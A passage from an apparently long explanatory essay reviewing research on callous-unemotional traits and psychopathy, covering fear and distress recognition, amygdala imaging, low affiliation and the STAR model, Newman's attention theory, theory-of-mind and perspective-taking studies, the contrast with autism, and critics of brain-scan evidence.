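Some callous young people recognise distress as well as their peers do. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues include a study of 320 eight-year-olds, 24 of whom had high CU traits without oppositional behaviour. These 24 were as accurate as the comparison children and quicker to respond to fear. In a study of 55 young offenders, those with high CU traits judged staff members' distress as accurately as the others did. In a third study, 16 girls with conduct problems and high CU traits were better at recognising fear than girls without those traits.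 All three groups were small, but the results count against the idea that a callous child must be unable to recognise fear in others.

Studies may disagree partly because they mix children who have been maltreated with children who haven't. In a study of 364 children at clinics, CU traits were associated with poorer emotion recognition among those with little or no history of maltreatment, but the pattern among maltreated children was inconsistent. The children with little or no such history are the most relevant to why an ordinary upbringing sometimes fails to instil concern for others.

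A more basic problem is that these tests measure cognitive empathy, while Blair's theory is about affective empathy. The boy with the cupboard could recognise every fearful face in a test and still fit the theory, as long as his brother's terror didn't bother him. Poor recognition is therefore only indirect evidence for the theory, and good recognition is only weak evidence against it.

*Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* found that autistic adolescents with higher CU traits were worse at recognising fear, with a standardised effect of −0.30, or −0.24 after allowing for IQ. CU traits had no detectable link with performance on theory-of-mind tasks. At least in this group, callousness was associated with a particular difficulty recognising fear rather than a general difficulty understanding minds.

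### How the amygdala responds to frightened faces

Brain responses test the theory more directly, since they don't depend on whether a child can name the expression. The first brain-scanning study of this kind in young people compared 12 with CU traits and disruptive behaviour, 12 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 12 who were healthy, all aged 10 to 17. They looked at faces and pressed a button to say whether each was male or female. The amygdala responded more to fearful faces than to neutral ones in the healthy and ADHD groups, but not in the CU group. The groups didn't differ in this way for angry faces, which is what Blair would predict.

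A second study compared boys who had both conduct problems and CU traits with boys who had neither. The right amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the first group, while the left responded in both groups. Because the study included no boys with conduct problems alone, it couldn't show that the difference was related to CU traits rather than to conduct problems.

*Amygdala Response to Preattentive Masked Fear in Children With Conduct Problems* (2012) compared 15 boys with conduct problems and high CU traits, 15 with conduct problems and lower CU traits, and 16 typically developing boys. Each fearful or calm face appeared for 17 milliseconds, and a different calm face replaced it before the boys could consciously see it. The right amygdala responded much less to fearful faces in the high-CU group than in the lower-CU group. The published statistics imply a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations.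 This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers measured the gap at a spot they had chosen because it showed the expected pattern.

However, the high-CU boys did not differ reliably from the typically developing boys. The lower-CU boys did, with an amygdala response about 0.9 standard deviations stronger. So the experiment is good evidence that there are at least two kinds of conduct problems, but weaker evidence that callous boys respond less than ordinary boys. One clear advantage of the brief exposure is that the boys can't have chosen to ignore faces they didn't know they had seen.

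In one study cited by Viding and McCrory, a weak amygdala response to fearful faces partly accounted for the link between CU traits and proactive aggression, which is planned and used to get something. A missing brake should make this kind of aggression more common. These samples are all small, however, and researchers dispute whether the imaging findings replicate.

Marsh and her colleague Elise Cardinale asked 33 healthy adults whether it was morally acceptable to make remarks that would cause another person fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. People with more psychopathic traits were more lenient about the frightening remarks but not the others, and their right amygdala was less active while they judged the frightening ones. Participants saw no frightened faces, so poor face-reading can't explain the result. It is less clear whether these people failed to anticipate the listener's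 fear or anticipated it and thought it mattered little.

### Does missing distress make a child callous?

Blair argues that other people's distress has little effect on the child, who therefore never learns to avoid causing it. But the lack of concern could come first. A child who doesn't care how others feel has less reason to watch their faces, and may get worse at reading them through lack of practice. Viding and McCrory point out that the brain evidence comes from studies that did not follow children over time, so it can't show which came first.

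Experiments on where children look don't settle the matter either. Mark Dadds and his colleagues argue that children with CU traits have trouble with emotions because they pay too little attention to important cues, above all the eyes. These children do recognise fear better when someone tells them to look at the eyes, so at least some of them have the ability and aren't using it. A baby who rarely looked at eyes could miss years of learning about distress, as Blair's theory requires, but a child who had already stopped caring might also stop looking. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues found that some studies detect no link between CU traits and attention to the eyes.

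A third possibility is that callousness and poor recognition share a cause. Researchers can look for a shared genetic cause by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's callousness predicts the other twin's difficulty recognizing fearful faces better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, the same genes probably affect both traits.

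*Genetic underpinnings of callous‐unemotional traits and emotion recognition in children* (2019) did this with 607 pairs, whose average age was about 14. Callous, uncaring traits were only weakly linked to poor recognition of fear and sadness. The correlation was −0.08 for fear and −0.12 for sadness, so differences in recognition were associated with only about 1% of the variation in callousness. Shared genetic influences accounted for all of this link. The genetic correlation was −0.33 for fear and −0.41 for sadness, where −1 would mean that exactly the same genetic differences raise callousness and lower recognition.

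Petitclerc, Henry and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic Correlation between Child Callous-Unemotional Behaviors and Fear Recognition Deficit*, studied 504 younger twin pairs in Quebec. They tested how well the children recognised emotions in faces at about seven and had teachers rate their behaviour. They too found that some of the same genetic influences contributed to callousness and poor recognition of fear, even after adjusting for other behaviour problems. The link with sadness disappeared after this adjustment, so the two studies agree only about fear.

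The genes that callousness and poor recognition share might contribute to each separately, or they might weaken a child's response to distress, which then makes the child callous. Either would produce the same genetic correlation. If the second explanation is right, anything else that weakens the response should also make a child more callous, including an experience that only one of two identical twins had. The study of 607 pairs found no significant sign of this. That is only weak evidence for a common genetic cause, because the links were so small and tests of this kind are so imprecise that the study could easily have missed such an effect.

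If callousness and difficulty recognising facial expressions had a common cause, Blair's theory could still stand, because he already traces both to the amygdala. But poor scores on a test of facial expressions would then be a by-product of whatever makes a child callous, so teaching such a child to name expressions might improve his scores without making him kinder.

### Finding distress unpleasant and wanting to help

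Under Blair's theory, the boy has a reason to care about his brother's fear, which he lacked under the low-fear theory. If the lights go out and his brother starts to cry, the boy finds the crying unpleasant and has a reason to make it stop. He could comfort his brother, but he could also shout at him, put on headphones or go to another room. A child who found crying unbearable might be especially keen to leave.

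So the theory explains why people avoid causing distress better than it explains why they relieve it. Blair acknowledges that the model also doesn't show how someone comes to see an act as immoral, only how they might come to see it as bad and something to avoid. The boy would probably be more likely to go to his brother, rather than away from him, if he were also fond of him.

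## The view that closeness and approval reward them little

Most children enjoy hugs, shared jokes and pleasing the people they like. Some researchers think callous children enjoy these things much less, and so have little reason to come to care about what other people care about. Psychologists use the word affiliation for seeking out and enjoying closeness with others. Essi Viding, who has studied CU traits for many years, called affiliation "a primitive capacity to resonate with others" in a conversation published in The Psychologist, and said it gives people a good feeling of belonging.

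### How enjoying people could teach a child to care

Suppose a girl gives her friend half a biscuit, and the friend grins and asks her to play. The girl enjoys the grin and the game, so she is quicker to share next time. She also starts to notice what upsets her friend, because an upset friend stops playing. Her mother's delight has a similar effect at home. Nobody has punished the girl and she hasn't hurt anyone, yet she has good reasons to find out what other people care about and to go along with it.

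If a boy gets no pleasure from the grin he receives for sharing a biscuit, sharing only leaves him with less to eat. He may still learn what pleases people, such as which teacher responds to flattery. But he has no reason to please them unless he wants something else from them.

The problem may grow over time. Viding told Mackenzie, in *BNA Interview Series*, that some children probably have a genetic tendency to react less to other people's happiness and distress. This changes how they get on with their parents, who may have some of the same difficulties. A baby who rarely smiles back is probably less fun to play with, and so may get less play.

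This account explains helping more easily than the fear and distress theories do, because a child who enjoys his brother's company has a reason to cheer him up. If it is right, callous children should be slow to help and to join in, as well as hurting others readily.

In *Why Should I?*, Paz, All and colleagues (2024) tested this with 135 children, aged five and a half on average. The children saw depictions of people who needed practical help, were upset or needed nothing, and suggested what to do. Those with higher CU traits offered less help and were less likely to suggest playing together. They were also worse at recognising that someone was in need, which may explain part of the difference. However, the reasons they gave for helping or playing were no more selfish than other children's. This is some evidence against the view, since a child who finds little reward in closeness and approval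 should help mainly when he wants something else. But five-year-olds may be repeating reasons they have heard from adults.

### The STAR model

In 2019, Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner published the Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model, which combines low affiliation with low fear. Boston University's *STARS parent report* (2024) is a questionnaire for measuring the two dispositions. For affiliative reward, parents answer whether their child talks about feelings with them and likes to be picked up and swung around. For sensitivity to threat, they answer whether the child needs comforting during thunderstorms and can tell from the parent's voice that the parent is angry or upset.

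In *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning*, Broussard, Vogel and colleagues (2026), including Waller and Wagner, explain how each disposition should matter. A child with little fear learns less from punishment, danger, and other people's anger and distress. This half of the model therefore includes much of both the low-fear theory and Blair's theory. A child with low affiliation starts and enjoys fewer of the interactions through which children become caring.

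The model predicts that CU traits will be highest in children who are both cold and fearless, because they have neither the love of company that gives a child a reason to be kind nor the fear that gives a child a reason to behave. Children with only one of these traits still have one of those reasons.

The STAR model is mainly about the primary variant, according to *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model*, a review of the anxious, secondary variant. The STAR model holds that children inherit these dispositions, which affect how warmly or harshly their parents treat them, and that this treatment in turn affects the children. Waller, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Fearlessness and low social affiliation as unique developmental precursors of callous-unemotional behaviors*, found that both dispositions contributed to callous behaviour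 in preschoolers, and that harsh parenting could increase the risk from fearlessness. An adoption study, described in a later section, helps separate what children inherit from how their parents treat them.

### Whether the two dispositions predict CU traits

Paz, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the sensitivity to threat and affiliative reward (STAR) model*, used parents' and children's reports on 11,878 young people aged nine to 12. Low affiliation and low sensitivity to threat were each associated with higher CU traits. In the parents' reports, the combination was also associated with CU traits beyond the two separate effects, as the model predicts.

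But low affiliation was also associated with conduct problems, anxiety and depression. A depressed child may get little pleasure from company and still feel a lot of guilt, so failing to enjoy other people can't be enough to make a child callous. This is easier to explain with the STAR model, which also includes low fear, than with a theory based on affiliation alone.

Domínguez-Álvarez, Romero and colleagues (2021), in *A Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Test of the Low Sensitivity to Threat*, found that fearlessness and low affiliation in Spanish preschoolers predicted increases in CU traits a year later. However, parents rated both temperament and CU traits, and a parent who sees a child as cold is likely to rate the child that way on both measures.

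Broussard and colleagues reduced this problem by having visiting researchers rate the temperament of 978 children from poor rural areas of the United States at several ages between six months and four years. Caregivers rated the children's CU traits at seven. Children who had been less affiliative had somewhat higher CU traits (standardised coefficient −0.14), but low affiliation did not predict symptoms of conduct disorder or ADHD. Low fear did not reliably predict CU traits, so the results support only the affiliation half of the model.

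Even that support is modest. Broussard and colleagues used all 39 temperament measures to predict CU traits in children whose data they had set aside for testing, and the measures explained only 2% of the variation. This may partly reflect crude measurement. The fear tests used scary masks and unfamiliar people, and a child's reaction to these may have little to do with how the child reacts to anger or punishment. A toddler who ignored the visitor could have been shy rather than cold.

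### Babies' interest in faces

If low affiliation comes before callousness, babies who later become callous might look at people less. Bedford, Pickles and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy*, studied 213 babies at about five weeks old. A researcher moved her own face, and separately a red ball, in front of each baby and scored how well the baby followed them. Babies who followed the face better relative to the ball had lower CU traits at two and a half. Judging by the published figures, a one standard deviation stronger preference for the face went with a CU score roughly 0.2 standard deviations lower.

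This is useful evidence because a five-week-old has had very little time to learn to avoid people. The link was not statistically significant among the 105 boys alone, but it also did not differ reliably between boys and girls. A bigger problem is that a baby may follow a face without enjoying it. The later CU questionnaire also included the statement "Shows little affection toward people", so its scores partly reflected low affection rather than a lack of concern.

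Bedford, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *The role of infants' mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition*, followed children for longer and found a weaker link. How much six-month-old babies looked at their mothers during two minutes of face-to-face play did not by itself predict CU traits at seven. Babies who looked less had higher CU traits later only if their mothers had also been relatively unresponsive in a separate play session. A weak interest in faces may therefore do little harm when a parent responds well, which makes it a poor explanation for callousness in a child from an ordinary home.

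### Boys who don't want to join in with laughter

Laughter is a good test of this view because it involves no punishment and no victim. A child who was only fearless, or only unmoved by others' crying, should still enjoy laughing with his friends.

O'Nions, Lima and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy*, compared 32 boys with disruptive behaviour and high CU traits, 30 with disruptive behaviour and lower CU traits, and 31 typically developing boys, all aged 11 to 16. The researchers scanned the boys' brains while they listened to real laughter, posed laughter and some crying. After the scan, the boys rated from 1 to 7 how much each sound made them want to join in or feel the emotion.

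The average rating for real laughter was 4.15 among typically developing boys and 3.26 among high-CU boys, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The high-CU boys also responded less in the anterior insula, a brain region that helps connect emotional sounds with feelings and the urge to act. This weaker response statistically accounted for about 27% of the gap in ratings, though the estimate was imprecise. Both groups of disruptive boys responded less than typical boys in a region that prepares movements such as laughing along.

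The high-CU boys could tell real from posed laughter about as well as the others. So they apparently understood the laughter, much as the boy with the cupboard understood his brother's crying, but felt less inclined to join in.

It is less clear that CU traits in particular explain the result. The boys with disruptive behaviour and lower CU traits gave an average rating of 3.54, which did not differ reliably from the average of either other group. The two disruptive groups did not differ reliably in their brain responses either. O'Nions and colleagues also point out that poor relationships may lead boys to respond less to laughter.

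People may also want to join in with laughter without finding it rewarding. *Reduced contagious yawning in psychiatric disorders*, a systematic review, reports that people with more psychopathic traits also catch yawns less easily. Catching a yawn brings no obvious pleasure, so these people may be less affected by others' behaviour in general. The laughter result is also consistent with Blair's theory, which treats happy expressions as rewards that depend on the same brain system as distress.

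### When cruelty pleases and kindness does not

Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked adults more directly what they enjoy about other people. Participants rated 23 statements, including "I enjoy treating others fairly" and "I enjoy embarrassing others", and completed a questionnaire on psychopathic traits. The first sample was 505 adults recruited online, and the second was 110 men in Britain, mostly students. The table gives the correlation between each kind of enjoyment and the total psychopathy score.

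| What participants said they enjoyed | Online adults | Men in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Being cruel to people or using them | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Being kind and fair | −0.45 | −0.19 |
| Admiration and attention | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Socialising in groups | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Foulkes and colleagues call this pattern "inverted" social reward, in which cruelty is enjoyable and kindness is not. Psychopathic traits were strongly linked to enjoying cruelty in both samples, but in the second sample the link with kindness was statistically significant only for the affective score, not the total score.

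"Inverted" may be too strong, because a negative correlation means only that people with more psychopathic traits enjoy kindness less than others do. They may still enjoy it, perhaps even more than cruelty. The psychopathy questionnaire also asks about callousness and manipulation, so some of the link with cruelty probably comes from asking about similar things twice.

*The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* reports a similar finding in adolescents. Those with high CU traits expected to feel more happiness and excitement, and less guilt and fear, when they imagined committing antisocial acts. But they might have been looking forward to what they would gain rather than to hurting anyone.

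In any case, a lack of pleasure in closeness doesn't explain pleasure in cruelty. It should make a child indifferent to other people, like the boy with the cupboard, who wanted the tablet and would presumably have been happy to get it without frightening his brother. A child who frightens his brother for fun must find something about it rewarding. Foulkes and colleagues suggest this could be either the suffering itself or the feeling of power.

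### Charm and the wish for admiration

The weakest part of this view is the claim that approval is barely rewarding to callous people. In both samples, adults with more psychopathic traits said they enjoyed admiration about as much as anyone else. Many psychopathic people are charming and grandiose, which would be odd if they didn't care what others thought of them.

Foulkes and colleagues also tested this with a reaction-time task, assuming that people respond faster for rewards they value more. The men in the second sample pressed a key as soon as a green square appeared, and won points if they were quick enough. In one version each point came with a pound sign, and in the other with Facebook's thumbs-up "Like" symbol. The researchers expected men with more psychopathic traits to be slower for Likes relative to pounds.

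Instead, men with more of the interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness and superficial charm, were relatively faster for Likes. The correlation was 0.30 when a quick response had an even chance of winning a point and 0.27 when it was certain to win one. This is weak evidence, because the points were worth nothing and psychopathic traits were unrelated to speed in either version on its own. Still, it doesn't suggest that these men are indifferent to approval.

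The STAR model is consistent with these results because it concerns closeness rather than admiration. But if a callous child enjoys praise, his parents should be able to use it to teach him. They may fail because he can win praise by charm or lying without adopting their values, or because praise for the wrong things can teach him the wrong lesson. Wright, Wachs and Huang (2021), in *Adolescents’ Popularity-Motivated Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors*, note that some teenagers who feel insecure about their status use aggression to defend or improve it.

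A child might badly want his parents' approval, a desire the AI researcher Steven Byrnes calls "approval reward", and still comfort his brother only when they are likely to find out. Fondness gives him a better reason, since he would want his brother to feel better whether or not anyone was watching. But people are fond of only some others, and most would also hate to lock a stranger's child in a dark cupboard. The pleasure they take in friends and family doesn't fully explain why.

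## The view that they take in others' feelings only when it serves a goal

The theories so far hold that callous people lack some feeling, whether fear, discomfort at others' distress or pleasure in company. The American psychologist Joseph Newman, who tested prisoners for decades, argued that the problem often starts with attention. A psychopathic person who is pursuing a goal may not react to another person's pain because he hasn't noticed it. If Newman is right, the same person could read people closely when he wants something from them but otherwise miss what they feel.

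### How a goal could shut other people out

Suppose a girl is chasing a ball across a playground when a small child cries out behind her. Without deciding to, she notices the cry, judges whether it matters and perhaps stops. Newman called this brief, automatic shift of attention "response modulation". He thought psychopathic people make the shift less readily, so when they are pursuing a goal, threats and other people's pain have little effect on them unless they bear on that goal.

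This would explain why the prisoners in Newman and Kosson's 1986 experiment learned normally when their only aim was to avoid losses, since they were then attending to the losses. When they were also trying to win money, the losses fell outside their main aim, and they learned less from them.

This view might also explain how someone can be both charming and callous. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, point out that a con artist has to think about what his victim believes and feels because the con depends on it. He has no such reason to do so in ordinary conversation.

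The low-fear theory and Blair's theory predict weak reactions to threat or distress in any situation, whereas Newman's theory predicts normal reactions as long as the person is already attending to the threat or distress.

### Fear that depends on attention

Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman tested this prediction on prisoners in 2011. Cues on a screen warned that an electric shock might follow, and the researchers measured the men's startle reflex by how hard they blinked at a sudden noise. The men's task was sometimes to attend to the warning and sometimes to attend to another feature of the display. Psychopathic prisoners showed the familiar weak startle only when they were already concentrating on the other feature when the warning appeared.

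The result is a problem for Marsh, who relied partly on the startle reflex to argue that psychopathy involves a specific deficit in fear. If these men could not feel fear, what they were attending to should not have mattered.

But many of the experiments that found weak reactions gave people no other task. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) notes that most earlier studies simply recorded participants' natural reactions as they looked at pictures. Newman's theory should predict normal reactions in that situation, because participants have no obvious goal to distract them. A defender could reply that people always attend to something, perhaps the colours in a picture rather than the gun it shows. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to test if researchers can explain every weak reaction afterwards by assuming that the person was attending to something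 else.

It is also unclear whether narrow attention is linked to callousness in particular. Soong, Booij and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional and attentional anomalies underlying triarchic psychopathic traits*, showed emotional pictures to 115 adults from the general public while recording their blinks and brain activity. Signs of an exaggerated "bottleneck" in attention were linked to boldness, and only in men. Meanness, the trait closest to CU traits, was linked to lower empathy scores. If narrow attention were the main cause of callousness, signs of the bottleneck should have been linked to meanness.

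Weak emotion might also cause the unusual attention, since frightening things normally grab people's attention by provoking fear. Snowden, Mitchell and Ojo (2022), in *Spatial Attention to Emotional Images and Psychopathic Personality Traits*, found that threatening pictures had less effect on the attention of people who scored high on meanness, and concluded that these people respond weakly to emotional information. Their task gave unreliable scores, though, so this is only weak evidence.

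### Boys who don't look at the eyes

In a 2006 study by Mark Dadds and his colleagues, boys with high CU traits recognised fear better when told to look at the eyes. Like the prisoners in the startle experiment, they had less difficulty once they attended to the right thing. However, the boys' task was to name the emotion, so they needed to look at the eyes to do it well. Newman's theory is about information that falls outside a person's goal, so it doesn't explain why someone would overlook information that would help him reach it. These boys may instead have had a weak habit of looking at eyes, whatever they were trying to do.

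### How well callous people read minds

Newman's theory assumes that callous people can understand others when they try. Rebecca Richell and colleagues tested this in 2003 with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which participants see photographs of the area around people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes each person's state of mind. Participants took the test at their own pace, and the 19 psychopathic men did about as well as the 18 comparison men.

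A study of 37 people can easily miss a modest weakness in theory of mind. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tests. The correlation was −0.126, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Song and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 388 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this weak. The typical study had about a 22% chance. Earlier reviews found stronger links for schizophrenia (about 0.5) and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.21).

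The popular idea that psychopathic people are unusually good at reading others has little support. They did no better at working out thoughts (a correlation of −0.146) than feelings (−0.118), although deception seems to depend mainly on knowing what others think. Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people's flattery and lies may be shallower than they look and rest on assumptions about people in general. But in samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, where strong psychopathic traits are most common, the average correlation was −0.107 and not reliably different from zero.

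Researchers also disagree about what the eyes test measures. Some think it measures only whether people can label expressions correctly. Song and colleagues found much the same correlation with other tests, so their result does not depend on what the eyes test measures.

Chang and colleagues think task difficulty explains some of the disagreement between studies. In one experiment, psychopathic adults could tell from a cartoon that a character loved an object, but had trouble telling whether the character loved the same object as somebody else. Longer and busier scenes may cause similar trouble. Sharp and Vanwoerden (2014) tested 342 adolescent psychiatric inpatients with a 15-minute film about a dinner party. Those with high CU traits were worse at judging what the characters felt. Chang and colleagues add that the guests are white and middle-class, which may put some viewers at a disadvantage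 for reasons unrelated to empathy.

*Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (Gillespie and Abu-Akel, 2025) used the same film and reported the opposite. Among 92 healthy adults, those with higher meanness scores made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into what characters did. But the average meanness score was 44 on a scale that runs to 57, which is very high for healthy volunteers, most of them young women. Gillespie and Abu-Akel describe their averages only as somewhat higher than in other Western samples. The scale may instead have been scored backwards, so that higher scores meant less meanness. If so, the meaner participants made more mistakes, and the study would agree with Song and colleagues.

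Callous people seem on average to be slightly worse than others at understanding minds. This weakness is too small to explain their callousness, and many of them do not have it.

### A test of whether people take another's view unasked

In all these tests, researchers tell people to work out what somebody thinks or feels, but nobody gives that instruction in daily life. In 2018, Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Baskin-Sommers therefore tested whether 106 male prisoners would take in another person's point of view when they had no need to.

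They used a dot-counting task. *Cognitive and Emotional Determinants of Automatic Perspective Taking in Healthy Adults* used the same task and describes each trial. A cross appears, followed by the word "you" or "he", a number from 0 to 3, and then a picture of a room. In the middle of the room is a human figure facing the left or right wall, and there are red dots on one or both of these walls. The participant says as quickly as possible whether the number matches how many dots he can see himself (if the word was "you") or how many the figure can see (if it was "he").

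The table gives four illustrative trials, in all of which the right answer is yes.

| Word | Number | Dots in front of the figure | Dots behind the figure | Do the two views differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| You | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| He | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| He | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the first two trials, the participant sees two dots and can ignore the figure. Yet most people answer trials like the second about 50 milliseconds more slowly than trials like the first. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, and the usual explanation is that people register that the figure sees only one dot, which briefly conflicts with their own count. The last trial produces the reverse effect, egocentric interference, in which a person's own view makes it harder to judge the figure's.

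Chang and colleagues report that the more psychopathic prisoners did as well as the others on "he" trials, so they could take the figure's view when they had to. Their own view also interfered with their answers as much as it did for the others. On "you" trials, however, the figure's view slowed them less. Not noticing someone else's point of view is an advantage in this task. Prisoners who were slowed less by the figure's view had also faced more assault charges.

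Drayton and her colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take another's perspective deliberately but are less inclined to do so automatically. This result has since inspired proposals to make perspective-taking compulsory in AI systems. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and high CU traits, explains that this could matter outside the laboratory because someone who considers other people's minds only when it is useful can hurt them without having to think about how they feel.

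### Whether counting dots involves reading minds

Because a figure that faces left also points left, people may look that way, count the one dot there and then need a moment to correct themselves, without thinking about what the figure sees. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that an arrow in place of the figure has similar effects. Santos, who helped run the prison study, has also found evidence for this objection. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) used a more sensitive measure and found as much interference in non-social conditions as in social ones. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* draws a similar conclusion from tests of adults, schoolchildren, and children who had recently gained their sight.

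*Does interference between self and other perspectives in theory of mind tasks* reports that people with more altercentric interference also had more egocentric interference, but did no better or worse on general tests of mental control. The effect is therefore probably not just a sign of being easily distracted. However, the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that people were taking the figure's perspective.

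If the figure works only as a pointer, the prison result may fit Newman's theory better. A man intent on his own count would be less distracted by any pointer, including an arrow. But he should also be less distracted by the extra dots on "he" trials, which are just as irrelevant. The psychopathic prisoners were not. Testing prisoners with arrows in place of the figure would help settle the question.

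Even if the task does measure perspective-taking, it covers only what another person can see, so someone who ignores where a stranger is looking might still notice a child screaming.

### Telling people to imagine someone's pain

Harma Meffert and colleagues came closer to testing concern for others in 2013. They scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders and comparison participants as they watched clips of hands, some of them being hurt. The researchers also hurt the participants' own hands in similar ways to compare the brain's response to watching pain with its response to feeling it.

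In most people the two responses overlap. Chang and colleagues report that the overlap was weak when the psychopathic participants simply watched the clips. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, the overlap became similar to the comparison group's. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes the change more cautiously, as a smaller reduction in activity rather than a full return to normal.

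A larger study points the other way. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The men looked at pictures of bodily harm and imagined it happening to themselves or to somebody else. When they imagined it happening to somebody else, the highly psychopathic men showed unusual brain activity. The amygdala and the insula, which is also involved in feeling pain, responded less in men with stronger interpersonal and affective traits. Decety and colleagues concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in the highly psychopathic men.

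Both studies asked people to imagine pain, so differences in the instructions don't obviously explain why the results disagree. Moving clips may be more vivid than still pictures, and the two groups of researchers analysed different aspects of brain activity. Meffert's study alone is not enough to conclude that psychopathic people have normal empathy but don't use it.

The brain response is also weak evidence of concern. A man could vividly imagine how much a crushed finger hurts and use that knowledge to threaten someone. To show that telling people to empathise makes them kinder, researchers would have to measure what participants did next, such as whether they gave up something to spare another person pain.

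### The contrast with autism

Autistic children can also seem uncaring, for example when they don't respond to somebody who is upset. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared them with callous children. The study included 96 boys aged nine to 16: 21 with conduct problems and high CU traits, 23 with conduct problems and lower CU traits, 21 autistic boys and 31 comparison boys.

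In one task, the boys heard a story in which a boy hides some chocolate from a girl, not knowing that she can see him through a window. They had to say where he thinks she will look. In another, they described short films of two triangles whose movements suggested actions such as tricking each other. Jones and colleagues also measured feelings by asking the boys how afraid they would be in various situations.

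| Group | Chocolate story (out of 14) | Moving triangles (out of 20) | Fear they would feel (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct problems, high CU traits | 14.0 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Conduct problems, lower CU traits | 13.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| Autistic | 13.2 | 11.2 | 3.1 |
| Comparison | 13.9 | 13.8 | 2.9 |

The autistic boys did worse than the comparison boys on both mind-reading tasks. The high-CU boys did not differ reliably from the comparison boys on either task, but they expected to feel less fear. They also said that if they hurt someone to get something they wanted, they would care less than the comparison boys about making the victim feel bad and more about being the boss. The autistic boys reported about as much concern for victims as the comparison boys did. The stories stated how the victim felt, so the autistic boys could care about it without having to work it out.

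This is good evidence that people can understand others without caring about them, and care about others without understanding them. It is weaker evidence that the high-CU boys' understanding was normal. The chocolate story was so easy that every high-CU boy got full marks. On the harder triangles task, they scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison boys, which is a fairly large gap, but the groups were too small to show whether it was real.

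In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) looked for the same contrast in 110 adults from the general public. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reports that they linked psychopathic traits to weaker emotional responses to others but not to poorer perspective-taking, and found the opposite pattern for autistic traits. The two difficulties can also occur together. Jones and colleagues cite a study of autistic children with behaviour problems in which those who also had psychopathic traits struggled both to understand other people and to respond to their distress.

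### Not noticing because of not caring

A lack of automatic perspective-taking, like trouble recognising fearful faces, could be a result of callousness rather than its cause. A child who doesn't care how others feel has little reason to make a habit of considering their point of view.

Experiments that instruct people to imagine others' feelings can't easily rule out this view. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* suggests that psychopathic people might respond weakly because they pay less attention to emotional things or because they are less motivated to respond. Telling someone to imagine another person's pain directs their attention to it and also gives them a reason to make the effort.

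Studies that follow children over time may be more informative. Chang and colleagues describe one in which theory of mind at four and a half did not predict CU traits at ten. In another, toddlers who reacted to people's distress with anger or hostility had more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy at age 23. These toddlers must have noticed the distress to react to it. Chang and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary, but it suggests that an unusual emotional reaction to distress can come before any failure to notice it.

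Newman's theory also has trouble explaining the boy with the cupboard. He used his brother's fear to get the tablet, so he must have been paying attention to it. The theory can explain why a boy might knock his brother over while running for the tablet and not look back, but not why he would frighten him on purpose and feel nothing. A defender could say that he attended to the fear only as a sign that his brother was about to give in, and not to how bad it was for his brother. But he expected the plan to work because he knew how bad it was.

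## The view that the science does not show an inborn moral deficit

The four views so far all hold that psychopathic people lack something, though they disagree about what it is, and their supporters often cite brain scans as evidence. A small group of critics thinks this evidence is much weaker than it looks. The most persistent are Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths, who work together in Canada, and Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto Mississauga. The American researcher Michael Koenigs, whose laboratory uses brain scans to study psychopathy, shares some of their doubts.

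In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that courts should stop using the psychopathy diagnosis. A US court first heard brain-scan research on psychopathy in 2009, in the homicide case of Brian Dugan, according to *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, an excerpt from the book in Nautilus. Larsen concludes that this research has found no reliable link between PCL-R psychopathy and any kind of brain abnormality. The critics deny that anyone has traced callousness to a defect people are born with, though they can accept that some people are callous.

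### A diagnosis that counts the crimes

Because the PCL-R counts past crimes, it is partly true by definition that psychopathic people commit a lot of crime.

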